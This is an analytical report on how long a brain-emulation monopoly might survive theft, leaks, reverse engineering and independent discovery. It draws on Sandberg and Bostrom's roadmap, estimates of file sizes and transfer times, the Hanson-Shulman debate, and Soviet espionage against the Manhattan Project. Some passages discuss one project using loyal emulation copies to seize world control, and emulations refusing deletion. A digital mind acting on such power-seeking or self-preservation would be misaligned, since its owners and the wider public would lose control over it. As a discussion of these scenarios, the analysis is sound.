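# How Long a Monopoly on Brain Emulation Could Last, Given Theft and Leaks

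## What a brain emulation monopoly would consist of

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of one particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain's owner would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the usual method, which is to scan a brain's structure in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on a large enough computer. The paper is a technology roadmap written after a 2007 workshop in Oxford for experts on neuroscience, brain scanning and computing.

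Emulation is a stricter standard than simulation. Sandberg and Bostrom model a brain as a system with state x, inputs I and outputs O, where x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if it also has the same update rule, f. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy would track the original exactly. A more practical standard is that the copy's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise.

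Nobody can emulate a human brain today, so any estimate of how long the first project could keep a monopoly assumes that someone eventually succeeds. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goal. Researchers have wiring maps and early models of whole fruit-fly brains, but no map of a human brain that shows every synapse (the junction where one nerve cell passes signals to another). Existing human-scale simulations use simplified neurons and inferred wiring. One simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time.

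If one project does succeed, it will own a skilled worker in the form of a file. A surgeon or chip designer takes decades to raise and train, but a second copy of an emulated one needs only a computer to run on and the time to transfer the data. If the hardware allows ten times human speed, each copy does a year's work in about five weeks. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists rapid economic growth among the likely results. It also warns that because emulations do not age or die, whoever controls them could fix a set of values in place for a very long time, in the worst case those of a stable totalitarian state.

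Copying an emulation would cost much less than running one, at least at first, and early emulations might be no faster than people. If so, the first owner's power would depend on how many copies it could afford to run. Sandberg and Bostrom also thought a firm would be unlikely to pay for the work unless it expected to keep some preferential hold on the result, but they left open how secure that hold would be.

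### The parts of an emulation project

In this report, a monopoly is the period in which only one project or state can make and run useful emulations. Making emulations requires different things from running them, and some of these are far easier to copy than others.

| What the monopolist holds | What it is for | Can someone copy it as a file? |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning equipment and method | Turning a preserved brain into images | The machines, no; drawings and protocols, yes |
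| Raw scans | The images themselves | Yes in principle, though the size is forbidding |
| Emulation software | Turning a scan into a running model, then running it | Yes |
| A tested emulation | A working model of a known person | Yes |
| Hardware base | Running emulations in useful numbers | No |
| Staff know-how | Making all the other parts work together | Only what someone has written down |

The scanning plant would be the hardest part to steal. Current methods destroy the brain. Technicians fix it chemically, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick and image each one, usually with an electron microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one advanced instrument costs between $0.5 million and $10 million to set up, and cite an estimate that imaging a human brain would take about 30,000 microscopes a decade at current effective speeds. They compare the necessary facilities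 to semiconductor factories. Faster methods may greatly reduce the number of machines needed, but a rival would still have to buy or build them.

The emulation software first has to line up the images, trace each cell through them, identify the synapses and cell types, and estimate how strongly each connection acts. This produces a database of parts. The software then runs the model by applying rules for how each part responds to its neighbours. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a complete parts list and correct local rules would be enough, even if the builders never learned how those parts produce thought. A thief would not need to understand the stolen emulation to run it either.

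The software and the parts list are not enough to establish that the emulation works. Sandberg and Bostrom expect a long series of emulations of worms, insects, mice and larger mammals before a human one, with checks along the way that trained animals keep what they learned. A tested emulation incorporates the results of that work, since its makers have already settled how much detail to include and which parameters are right. Someone who took an untested one would still have to find out whether it works.

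The monopoly would also include tacit knowledge, the skill that people have but that plans and files do not record. Brain scanning probably depends on a lot of it. Zanichelli and colleagues note that cutting tissue into clean slabs a millimetre thick gets harder as brains get bigger, and that missing sections are a leading cause of the errors that people later have to correct by hand. Written protocols only partly help with these problems.

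A monopolist would not have all of this to itself, even at the start. Sandberg and Bostrom sort the necessary technologies by who pays for them. The mass market pays for faster computers, and ordinary research budgets pay for microscopy and image processing. Only a few areas are specific to emulation, such as handling very large numbers of tissue blocks, scanning at high volume and inferring a cell's function from its image. A monopolist's secrets would mostly be in these areas, because a rival could buy or borrow much of the rest.

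### Four ways a monopoly ends

*Theft* occurs when an outsider or a disloyal insider deliberately takes files, devices or documents. A hacker who copies the emulation commits theft, and so does an engineer who walks out with a case of disks.

A *leak* is any loss of exclusive knowledge, whether by publication, sale, defection or carelessness. Examples include an engineer explaining the method to a new employer, or a manager approving a conference talk that reveals too much. Theft and leaks overlap, since a stolen document also gives away knowledge, but they require different defences. Guards and encryption work against thieves but do little to stop former staff from sharing what they remember.

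*Reverse engineering* means working out how a thing is made by studying the thing or its behaviour. A competent rival with the emulation file could examine the parts list and the update rules directly, although neither would show how to prepare and scan a second brain. A rival who could only observe the emulation's behaviour, say as a paying customer, would learn much less. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would most likely invent one, because a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. They call the result a simulation. A simulation of an emulation might still do some of the emulation's work well enough to sell, and the monopolist would then lose income even though its secret had not leaked.

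*Independent discovery* needs no contact with the first project. Sandberg and Bostrom found no single technology that the others must wait for, so several groups could make progress on many of them at once and succeed at about the same time. A public demonstration by the first project would also remove the largest scientific doubt in the roadmap for every rival and its investors, even if the project kept all its files safe. That doubt is whether brains have "scale separation", meaning a level of detail below which the finer workings make no difference to the behaviour that matters. Without scale separation, emulation is infeasible.

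None of the four ends a monopoly immediately. After a rival gets hold of a secret, there is a copying delay before it can use it, and the length of the delay depends on the secret. Running a stolen emulation requires only suitable computers, while using a stolen scanning protocol requires a factory, staff and years of practice. Theft of a single file could therefore break the monopoly on running emulations while leaving the monopoly on making new ones intact, perhaps for a long time. If the stolen emulation is a versatile worker, the thief might not need to make new ones.

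### How large the files are

The file's size partly determines whether anyone could steal it. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the storage a human emulation would need at increasing levels of biological detail. Most workshop participants thought emulation would succeed somewhere between levels 4 and 6.

Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons. It has about 10¹⁵ connections at 8 bytes each, which makes 8,000 terabytes, or 8 petabytes. Level 5 adds the electrical state of the cell membranes: 10¹⁵ small compartments with ten one-byte variables apiece, or 10 petabytes. Level 6 adds the concentrations of a hundred or so chemicals in each of 10¹⁶ compartments, and the total jumps to 10¹⁸ bytes, an exabyte. (A petabyte is a thousand terabytes, an exabyte a thousand petabytes and a zettabyte a thousand exabytes.)

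A later calculation supports the lower figures. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) calculates the storage needed just to list every synapse in the brain. Each synapse takes between 9 and 46 bytes, depending on whether the list gives positions and sizes as well as connections. For 86 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each, the list takes about 4 to 20 petabytes. This wiring list could not run as an emulation, but its size is in the same range as levels 4 and 5.

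The size of the raw images, by contrast, can be estimated from a measurement. Shapson-Coe et al. (2024) imaged about one cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex with an electron microscope, producing 1.4 petabytes of data that covered some 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* gives the same total for a piece of tissue half the size of a grain of rice. That is about 0.00007% of a brain, so a whole brain would take roughly 2 zettabytes. Zanichelli et al. reach 2 to 2.8 zettabytes by counting voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 nanometres across at two bytes each. The 2008 roadmap's estimate of one zettabyte for a full set of compressed images has therefore held up well.

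A thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection running continuously at full speed could transfer 1.25 gigabytes a second.

| What moves | Size | Time at 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| One terabyte of anything | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes |
| One petabyte of anything | 1 petabyte | 9 days |
| Images of one cubic millimetre of cortex | 1.4 petabytes | 13 days |
| Emulation, level 4 (spiking network) | 8 petabytes | 74 days |
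| Emulation, level 5 (electrical state) | 10 petabytes | 93 days |
| Emulation, level 6 (chemical state) | 1 exabyte | 25 years |
| Raw images of a whole brain, 25-nanometre voxels | 128–180 exabytes | 3,200–4,600 years |
| Raw images of a whole brain, 10-nanometre voxels | 2–2.8 zettabytes | 51,000–71,000 years |

At levels 4 and 5, the finished emulation is some 200,000 to 350,000 times smaller than the finest raw images. It is also more useful, since the owner has already done the tracing, fitting and testing. A thief would therefore want the emulation and the software that runs it rather than the images. But the emulation would still be far larger than the weights of any present AI model, and copying it would take two or three months of continuous traffic at full speed, which gives a watchful owner plenty of time to notice.

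Moving an emulation on disks could be faster than sending it over a network. A level-4 emulation fills about 270 drives of 30 terabytes each, which would fit in a van. The raw images would fill more than 60 million. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 zettabytes for all the world's digital storage in 2025, so the raw images of one brain would take up at least an eighth of it. The owner might well never keep them.

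The least certain assumption behind this conclusion is the required level of detail. If level 6 is necessary, the emulation is an exabyte, and stealing it over one such line would take a generation. Two workshop participants thought that level 8 or 9, at 100 exabytes to a zettabyte, might be necessary at first. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it quite possible that early emulations would include more detail than later ones, because nobody would yet know what was safe to leave out. The file would then be largest when the monopoly was new, and would become easier to steal as its owner learned how to shrink it.

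The figures could also be too high. Estimates of the number of synapses in a brain run from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and the roadmap used the highest. With the lowest estimate, a level-4 emulation would be 0.8 petabytes and take about a week to transfer.

Compression could bring the size of a scan closer to that of an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a method that shrinks electron-microscope data up to 128 times without making neurons harder to trace afterwards. A whole-brain scan compressed this way would still be 16 to 22 exabytes, which would take at least four centuries to send over the thief's line. But they estimate that a human wiring map could need anywhere from one petabyte to 100 exabytes of storage, depending on the compression. Near the bottom of that range, a scan would be as portable as an emulation, and a rival with good software of its own might prefer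 it.

The thief also needs hardware to run the stolen emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for emulating mammalian-scale brains. A leading AI chip in their comparison holds 288 gigabytes, so a level-4 emulation would fill the memory of about 28,000 of them. A large state or technology company could obtain that many, but a criminal gang probably could not. If the first project had built special-purpose chips to run its emulations, an option that Sandberg and Bostrom took seriously, even a well-equipped thief would have to adapt the file to other machines or copy the chips too.

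## Hanson and Shulman on whether the first project's secrets would leak

In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the researcher Carl Shulman argued about how far ahead of its rivals the first emulation project could get. The exchange took place on Overcoming Bias, a blog Hanson then shared with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson and Yudkowsky were debating whether a single AI could improve itself quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world, which they called going "foom". Yudkowsky expected hand-written AI to arrive first and Hanson expected emulations, so on 22 November Hanson posted "Emulations Go Foom", describing how he thought they would arrive. Shulman objected in the comments and, the same day, in a guest post called "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints both posts with the authors' comments.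 Neither Hanson nor Shulman had a real emulation project to point to, so they argued from how firms, governments and people usually behave.

### Hanson's case for a lead of about a year

Hanson argues that an emulation has little direct value if it costs more to run than any person earns, even after allowing for its speed. Exclusive rights to make one that costs less than most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. Society might therefore do well to spend a trillion on a project with a 1% chance of success, but Hanson doubts that anyone who controls that much money would believe the pitch, since so many clever-sounding people make wild claims. Once a 1% chance costs less than a billion, he expects dozens of groups to try, even if copycats are likely to profit more.

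In Hanson's scenario, most of these groups fail. Few investors put up with ten years of losses, and the remaining groups learn from each failure what to avoid. Eventually one group makes an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative, though perhaps very expensive to run. When the news gets out, investors put much more money into the whole field. If there were many very different ways to emulate a brain, the other groups might have to retool before they could copy the successful one. Hanson could not imagine that many ways, so he found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

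The leader's next job is to cut costs. Hanson expects easy savings of several orders of magnitude from simplifying the software and checking that the emulation stays sane, followed by a long run of small improvements. When the cost falls well below the wages in some profession whose members are available to scan, someone starts selling emulations. Selling may cause more leaks, but Hanson thinks the revenue would be too large to refuse. Regulators would still have to approve the product, and employers would have to reorganise around it, which could take months or years. The first group to emulate a person, the first to sell, and the first to reach the much lower costs that bring in the most money might not be the same. Hanson expects fierce competition and many leaks throughout.

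Some people would become enormously rich in this scenario, and a leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. But Hanson does not see how one project could take over without a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

Hanson supports this by comparing earlier jumps in growth. Humans gained a vast lead over other animals because those animals could not copy them. Useful genes rarely cross between species, and chimpanzees could not pick up what people taught each other through language. Farming and industry, however, spread among people who could watch and imitate their neighbours. In a 2011 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson said that farming spread roughly half through the first farmers moving into new territory and half through people already living elsewhere copying them and interbreeding with them. "Leaky farmers and industrialists had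 far smaller leads," he wrote in 2008. In an earlier post, he also listed shared standards as one thing that narrows the gap between the best competitor and the rest, because rivals with similar designs can make better use of leaks.

Hanson's comparison with farming and industry supports less than he wanted, because it concerns how much of the new economy the first movers ended up with rather than how long they were alone. Farming took thousands of years to spread across Europe, and Britain's industrial lead lasted for decades. The figure of about a year comes instead from Hanson's belief that there are few ways to emulate a brain and that money would move quickly once one of them worked.

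James Miller, an economist who also wrote a guest post, gave a reason to think that rivals would have plenty of warning. He expected the first emulation to be a prestige project that lost money. A group with $300 million could rent off-peak computing and, if it needed only a thousand hours to prove its success, use roughly $3 billion worth of hardware. The emulation might take ten seconds to do one second of thinking. Nobody would hire it, but everyone would then expect the cost to fall, years before emulations dominated the economy. If Miller is right, the first project would spend much of its lead with an emulation too slow and expensive to use.

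### Selling the work without selling the worker

Shulman disputed that the leader's secrets would begin to leak once it started selling, because an emulation can earn money without leaving its owner's computers. Sped-up emulations could write songs, books and computer games, and the project could sell these through an existing company's website without saying who had made them. Emulations could also talk to paying customers over internet telephone lines, which Shulman thought would bring in money "with extreme safety from the theft of their software". If the project needed more hardware, it could anonymously approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives. To prove what it had, it might offer to write a complex original text on any subject immediately on request, which an emulation running a thousand times faster than a person could do.

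In the original comments on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked why first movers should have an especially large advantage in this technology. One reader answered that an owner can often keep software a trade secret by leaving the program on its own server, which is impossible for most other products. A car maker, for example, has to sell the car, and a competitor can buy one and take it apart. Yudkowsky agreed, pointing out that many information companies keep their source code private and sell services.

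Shulman also thought the leading project would have good reason to delay selling its technology. As long as only one project can make cheap emulations, it faces no real competition in any market it enters. If it sells the technology, it loses sole control, because intellectual property rights are not secure, and prices fall in all of those markets at once. Each month it spends improving its emulations before a sale also makes them worth more.

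The project would also need fewer outsiders. By the time an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, the project can have a copy study a new field at high speed and then duplicate that trained copy as often as it likes. Shulman concluded that this would be cheaper than hiring staff or collaborating with competitors. Firms commonly leak know-how through new employees and joint ventures, so a project that stopped hiring and collaborating would probably leak less.

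Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. When the project keeps an emulated engineer for its own research, it gives up the rent it could have charged, and that lost rent is part of the research's cost. If firms gained much by supplying themselves, they would merge into large conglomerates, but breaking up conglomerates usually makes them more efficient. Miller added that a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow whatever it needed to catch up. Shulman replied that lenders must be able to trust the courts, and that a firm seeking such large loans would risk attracting a government that wanted to seize the technology.

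Hanson is right that waiting has a downside, but his objection does not show that the leader ever has to hand over its files. A project that sells services from its own machines can collect much of the rent and still keep the secret. A commenter on Overcoming Bias made what seems a better case against waiting, which is that the leader does not know how far ahead it is. A competitor may be closer than the leader thinks, or may have just sped up, and whoever sells first could use the money to overtake a more secretive rival. If dozens of projects were about a year apart, as Hanson imagined, waiting would be risky. It would look much more sensible if the next project were five years behind. Hanson and Shulman therefore disagree about selling partly because they disagree about the size of the lead.

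### Whether a government would step in

Shulman thought the behaviour of private firms mattered little, because he very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands. Emulations would soon outnumber people and drive wages below what a human needs to live. They would upset the military balance, and democracies would have to either deny them the vote or hand them political power. He thought governments were less likely to allow this knowingly than to let private citizens own nuclear missiles. A state that took over the project could give it a large share of the country's server farms and would not need to sell anything.

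Hanson told Shulman that Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants". He argued that emulation resembles any other technology that lets its users undercut competitors. Firms and countries would adopt emulations because they were cheap, unlike nuclear weapons, which are useful only for war. He also said that most large technologies eventually have large effects, yet governments have left electronics mostly unregulated. A week later he added that people who treat a new technology as a war can bring about the war they fear, and that governments have wasted a lot of money on technological races they thought they had to win.

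Shulman predicted that states would pursue secret national projects without treaties backed by inspection. He said he would prefer such treaties, and he wanted the work done openly enough to avoid an arms race. Miller similarly predicted that trillions of dollars would go to rival government projects and that the United States and China would both take risks to develop brain emulation first.

It is less clear that seizure would reduce leaks overall. A government project has no customers and can use a professional counterintelligence service. But if a state nationalises a company and takes over server farms, other states will notice and learn that emulation works and that a government considers it worth seizing. Seizure would then reduce the risk from departing employees but increase the risk from foreign spies.

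### Whether copies of one person would keep a secret

Shulman also disputed the general claim that secrets leak. He said companies quite commonly keep technical secrets for at least a few months, citing Google and the investment firm Renaissance, and that armed forces have kept many secrets for much longer when the people involved supported the aim. He attributed Soviet success in learning about the atomic bomb to nuclear scientists who sympathised with Communism, and noted that counterintelligence against the Nazis had gone better.

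Hanson answered that he had never said secrets are impossible to keep, only that human projects leak far more to each other than humans leaked to chimpanzees. That is surely true, but it is a much weaker claim than that a lead would last about a year. A project could keep a secret for thirty years and still leak far more than humans leaked to chimpanzees.

Shulman adds that an emulation project could choose its workforce one person at a time. It would scan a few people who had the right skills and believed in its aims, and use them as templates. Instead of thousands of experts with mixed loyalties, it could then employ millions of copies that all started with the same goals. It could test copies exhaustively, including with tests that destroyed them, and inspect their software directly. To stop opinions from drifting, it could regularly replace working copies with fresh ones from an old saved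 state, and have earlier versions check how any change had affected later ones. A company could do something similar with the chief executive's family and close friends.

Hanson thought a profit-seeking firm would choose templates who stayed sane as emulations and could earn high wages, and he saw no reason why such people should be fanatically loyal. He also didn't think a shared origin would keep them together. "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" he asked. He thought some early emulations would have strong ideological commitments, but he doubted that their copies would cooperate well enough to hold a cartel together, and he thought learning to change human nature would take time. Shulman replied that the copies would know that uncontrolled competition would follow if their group broke up, and that they could settle disputes by voting and enforce the result on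 one another.

The next day Shulman tried to show that Hanson's own scenario required very obedient emulations. He imagined a Google server farm running millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, who specialises in one computer language. A new language replaces it, copies of another programmer do the new work more cheaply, and the Alices can no longer pay for the hardware they run on. In Hanson's economy they would have to accept deletion, and most other emulations would expect the same fate before long. Shulman argued that if they would accept this, a single project could also use them to take control of the world, and that otherwise human owners should not expect to keep their property.

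Shulman (2010) developed the idea further in *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms*, which describes "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Hanson responded in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, and argued that loyalty on this scale would have serious drawbacks. Copies that work on different tasks learn different things and may be hard to merge back into one mind. If the project keeps resetting them all to a single saved state, it loses much of what they have learned and ends up with workers who are fairly good at everything but worse at each job than a specialist. Evolution and culture have long shaped people to work in loyal teams, so pushing loyalty further might weaken other abilities, such as mental agility. Hanson thought a contract would be enough for the Alices. Each emulation could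 agree before its creation to end when it could no longer pay its way, which would require much less than devotion to a group.

These are reasonable objections to a superorganism that runs a civilisation, but they are weaker against a project that needs its staff to keep quiet for a few years. Hanson accepts in the same post that teams and firms often achieve strong loyalty, and that copies of one highly trained emulation could agree somewhat more easily. His contracts are also a poor substitute for loyalty in protecting secrets, because a court cannot undo a leak once a rival has learned the design.

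Yudkowsky and Hanson discussed the same subject in their 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street. Hanson said that firms in every industry try to keep secrets and fail. Yudkowsky replied that a firm could succeed if it spent more. When Hanson asked why firms did not do so, Yudkowsky gave the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications for the American government, as an example of an organisation that did. Two years later Edward Snowden, a contractor who objected to the agency's surveillance, gave journalists a large collection of its documents. The leak weakened Yudkowsky's example, although it fits Shulman's condition that people keep secrets when they support the aim. A fairly simple answer to Hanson's question is that most trade secrets are not worth the cost of guarding them like state secrets, but one worth trillions of dollars might be.

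### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Hanson remarked that he could not imagine many ways to emulate a brain, and the participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop mostly expected success at one of three levels of detail. Even with so few options, a rival that had chosen the wrong one might have built the wrong scanning plant, and replacing equipment on the scale of a semiconductor factory would probably take more than a year. But the fact such a rival most needs to know is very short. An engineer could tell a friend over dinner that a model of the cells' electrical state is enough and the chemistry can be left out, and save the friend's employer years of work.

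The size of a team's lead also depends on how many separate insights matter. In the 2011 debate Hanson said that if each team has thirty insights that the others lack, and all of them gradually leak, no team gets far ahead. A team that holds the only insight that matters could have a large lead. A member of the audience pointed out that one key idea is also easier to leak than a large body of connected knowledge, so such a lead might end suddenly.

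Hanson conceded in 2008 that the order in which the technologies arrive could matter. If scanning and modelling are ready early, everyone waits for computers to get cheaper, and emulations replace workers gradually. If computers are already cheap when one group finds the last missing piece of the modelling, that group almost immediately has workers who cost far less than people. He accepted that the group could then gain enormous wealth and use it as it liked. It might therefore profit from its secret before anyone else could learn it.

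The first project could probably become very rich while keeping its emulation files on its own computers, but it would have to turn down a great deal of money, and the amount would grow as emulations became useful in more kinds of work. Shulman's examples are all products that can be delivered electronically, as much skilled work can, but some customers would want the emulation on their own premises. A bank or an army might refuse to send its confidential files to someone else's computers. Distance is also a problem for very fast emulations. If a message takes a tenth of a second to reach the customer's machines and return, an emulation running at a thousand times human speed experiences a wait of 100 seconds. Another commenter on Overcoming Bias noted that if 10,000 different businesses could use emulations, a secretive owner would have to build all those businesses itself, while an owner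 that sold emulations could let established companies do the work at the same time and take a share.

Shulman's loyal copies would arrive too late to protect the first secret, namely which approach worked. He assumed that a billion-dollar project might employ thousands of people, of widely varying quality, before it had a working prototype. Those people would still know which approach worked after emulations replaced them. Choosing templates carefully could do more to protect later secrets, such as the many small savings that make an emulation cheap. In Hanson's scenario most of the profit comes from those savings, so they may be the secrets most worth protecting.

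A single disloyal copy could leak the project's secrets, so the risk grows with the number of copies. If each of a million copies had an independent one-in-a-million chance of leaking in a given year, the chance that at least one would leak is about 63%. But copies of the same person are not independent. Testing a few might show how nearly all of them would behave, and the project could reject a bad template before making more copies. If the tests missed a grievance, or an argument that could change that person's mind, a very large number of copies might become disloyal at about the same time. Earlier secret projects provide evidence of how often human staff leak, but there is no such evidence yet for copies.

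## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, is probably the best-documented secret project in history. It tested its first bomb at the Trinity site in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. The United States was the only country with the weapon for those four years and six weeks, even though Soviet agents had been reading British and American papers about it since 1941. The monopoly lasted about four times as long as the lead Hanson expected for emulation.

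An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, and separating it from the rest takes enormous plants. A nuclear reactor turns some of the more common uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists can extract much more cheaply. A uranium-235 bomb is simple to design because a charge can fire one piece into another down a gun barrel. Plutonium would start reacting too early in a gun and fizzle, so designers have to use implosion, in which precisely shaped explosives surround the plutonium and crush it from all sides at once.

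### What the spies passed on

In September 1941 John Cairncross, a minister's private secretary in London, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, in which a committee of British physicists concluded that a bomb was feasible. Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) notes that the Soviet government had this information about as early as American scientists did. The Soviets did nothing with it for a year. According to the historian David Holloway (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Stalin's secret police and foreign intelligence, suspected a trap because his British agents' material seemed too good. Stalin ordered a research project in September 1942. The physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of it, with about 20 scientists.

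In March 1943, stolen papers filled two gaps in the Soviet physicists' work. The physicists had considered only reactors in which the uranium is mixed evenly with the material that slows down neutrons, and had calculated that these would need enriched uranium. When they learned that the Americans and British were planning reactors with natural uranium, they reconsidered and almost immediately found the right arrangement, a lattice of separate lumps of uranium. They also learned that such a reactor would make plutonium and that plutonium could fuel a bomb.

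The most damaging leaks came from Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory. Klaus Fuchs, a German émigré, worked there with the British team, and Theodore Hall was the laboratory's youngest physicist. Both men passed on the fact that a plutonium bomb has to use implosion, which the historian Michael Gordin singled out as crucial in a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010). Soviet physicists could not yet have discovered this themselves because they had no plutonium to measure. David Greenglass, a Los Alamos machinist, added information about the shaped explosives and the device that starts the chain reaction.

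Historians differ on how complete the stolen design was. Gordin describes a basic idea of implosion without dimensions or formulas. Holloway thinks Fuchs supplied a rather detailed description, and Ord says Fuchs provided very detailed information in October 1945. The first Soviet bomb followed the American design, which favours Holloway and Ord. Yulii Khariton, the chief Soviet bomb designer, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

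Historians are still finding Soviet atomic spies. In 2019 Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified a fourth at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). An associate told an informant that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", but the files that might show what he worked on were still classified. His information may not have saved the Soviets any more time, because they already had much of the design from other sources, but it could have helped them confirm what those sources sent.

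Beria distrusted everything his agents obtained, so he set up parallel laboratories to check it. Only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies could read the material, and they first had to sign a promise not to pass it on. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his ideas came from. He instead suggested promising lines of research in meetings and seminars, and Soviet physicists then did the research independently (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). Many of them credited him with remarkable scientific intuition. These precautions protected the Soviet project's sources and guarded against false information, but the project gave up some of the time it could have saved.

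### What the Soviet project learned without spies

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published an official history of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, expected its scientists to disperse after the war and talk. He wanted the report to make clear what they could discuss and what they could go to prison for revealing. The report could include a fact if a well-equipped laboratory could have worked it out within one to two years. Smyth therefore described isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production, but not implosion.

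The physicist Leo Szilard thought the Smyth Report "clearly indicates the road along which any other nations will have to travel". He is quoted in *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a symposium on Gordin's book about the monopoly. Gordin considers open publications like the report more important to the Soviet project than espionage. Ord thinks the report was of relatively little use to the project, because spies had already supplied much of its content. Both may be right, because the report had different kinds of readers. Kurchatov probably learned little from it, but he could not give stolen papers to thousands of engineers and plant workers. The Soviet government translated the report and distributed it widely.

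Attempts to hide information also revealed some of it. The first edition of the Smyth Report contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which waste products build up and can stop the chain reaction. American officials removed it from the next edition. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and realised from the deletion that the problem was important. Earlier, during the war, the physicist Georgii Flerov had noticed that American journals no longer carried work on fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

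The bombing of Hiroshima proved that an atomic bomb would work, which every government had been held back by doubting. In May 1945, after years of receiving intelligence, Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee and made the bomb the country's highest priority, a far stronger response than any spy's report had produced.

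Soviet physicists also contributed a good deal. In 1941, before the German invasion stopped their work, Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich calculated that about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. When the KGB claimed in the 1990s that espionage rather than science had produced the Soviet bomb, Khariton and Yuri Smirnov rejected the claim in a lecture covered in *Soviet scientists speak out*. Khariton had an obvious interest in crediting the scientists, and he admitted that the first design was a copy. But the Soviet Union still needed people who could understand the design, test it and make the plutonium.

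### Why uranium and reactors set the pace

In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough uranium. A graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes, and in 1943 the Soviet project had only a couple. Groves had been buying up the world's supply through a secret trust. According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the trust controlled 97% of the known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo.

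The Soviet Union eased its uranium shortage by finding new deposits and seizing German stocks. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the German town of Neustadt. Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year on the first experimental reactor, which started in December 1946. One lucky find may therefore have saved as much time as all the espionage did, by the lower estimates. In 1946 the Soviet authorities found large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains, in their zone of Germany. They also found uranium in Central Asia, where, according to The New York Review of Books, they used prison labour to mine it.

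By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet programme. About half of them searched for uranium or mined it, and at least 200,000 others worked in construction. The plants were difficult to run as well as to build. Problems with plutonium production closed the first production reactor for a year, and the enrichment plants made no highly enriched uranium until 1951. The 1949 test shocked Washington, but it came two years after the date Kurchatov had originally promised.

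American spending was distributed in a similar way. Ord calculates that scientific research, including all of Los Alamos, made up only 8% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while building facilities made up about two thirds. Stealing all the research would therefore have saved a rival about a twelfth of the cost. As Ord points out, this figure understates the value of the research, because good physicists were scarce even though they were cheap to employ. But it still helps explain how the United States could lose so many secrets and keep its monopoly for four years.

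### How much time espionage saved

Most estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb program are between one and two years. Ord gives this range and cites the historian Richard Rhodes for the upper figure. Rhodes reasons that the Soviet Union learned of the plutonium route from spies in March 1943 and would otherwise have learned of it 29 months later, in August 1945. The Federation of American Scientists also mentions estimates of about two years. But for most of those 29 months Kurchatov had a small wartime laboratory and very little uranium, so he could not have used all of the head start.

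Holloway says Soviet physicists could have built the bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly. Gordin thinks it would probably have taken them "not much longer". A reviewer of Gordin's book in the Jackson Free Press writes that none of the spy data was crucial, which is hard to reconcile with Gordin's own account of the plutonium warning. If Kurchatov had built a plutonium gun, he would have had to restart the design once he had enough plutonium to discover the problem.

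The Soviet enrichment programme gives a rough check on these estimates. It produced highly enriched uranium in 1951, and a gun-type uranium bomb is easy to design. Soviet designers could probably have tested one that year or soon after, even if they had never solved implosion. This suggests the monopoly would have lasted about six years without the stolen bomb design. The estimate does not fully exclude the effect of spying, because the enrichment plants had also benefited from foreign information. If espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years, it shortened the monopoly by a fifth to a third.

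### Britain, France and China

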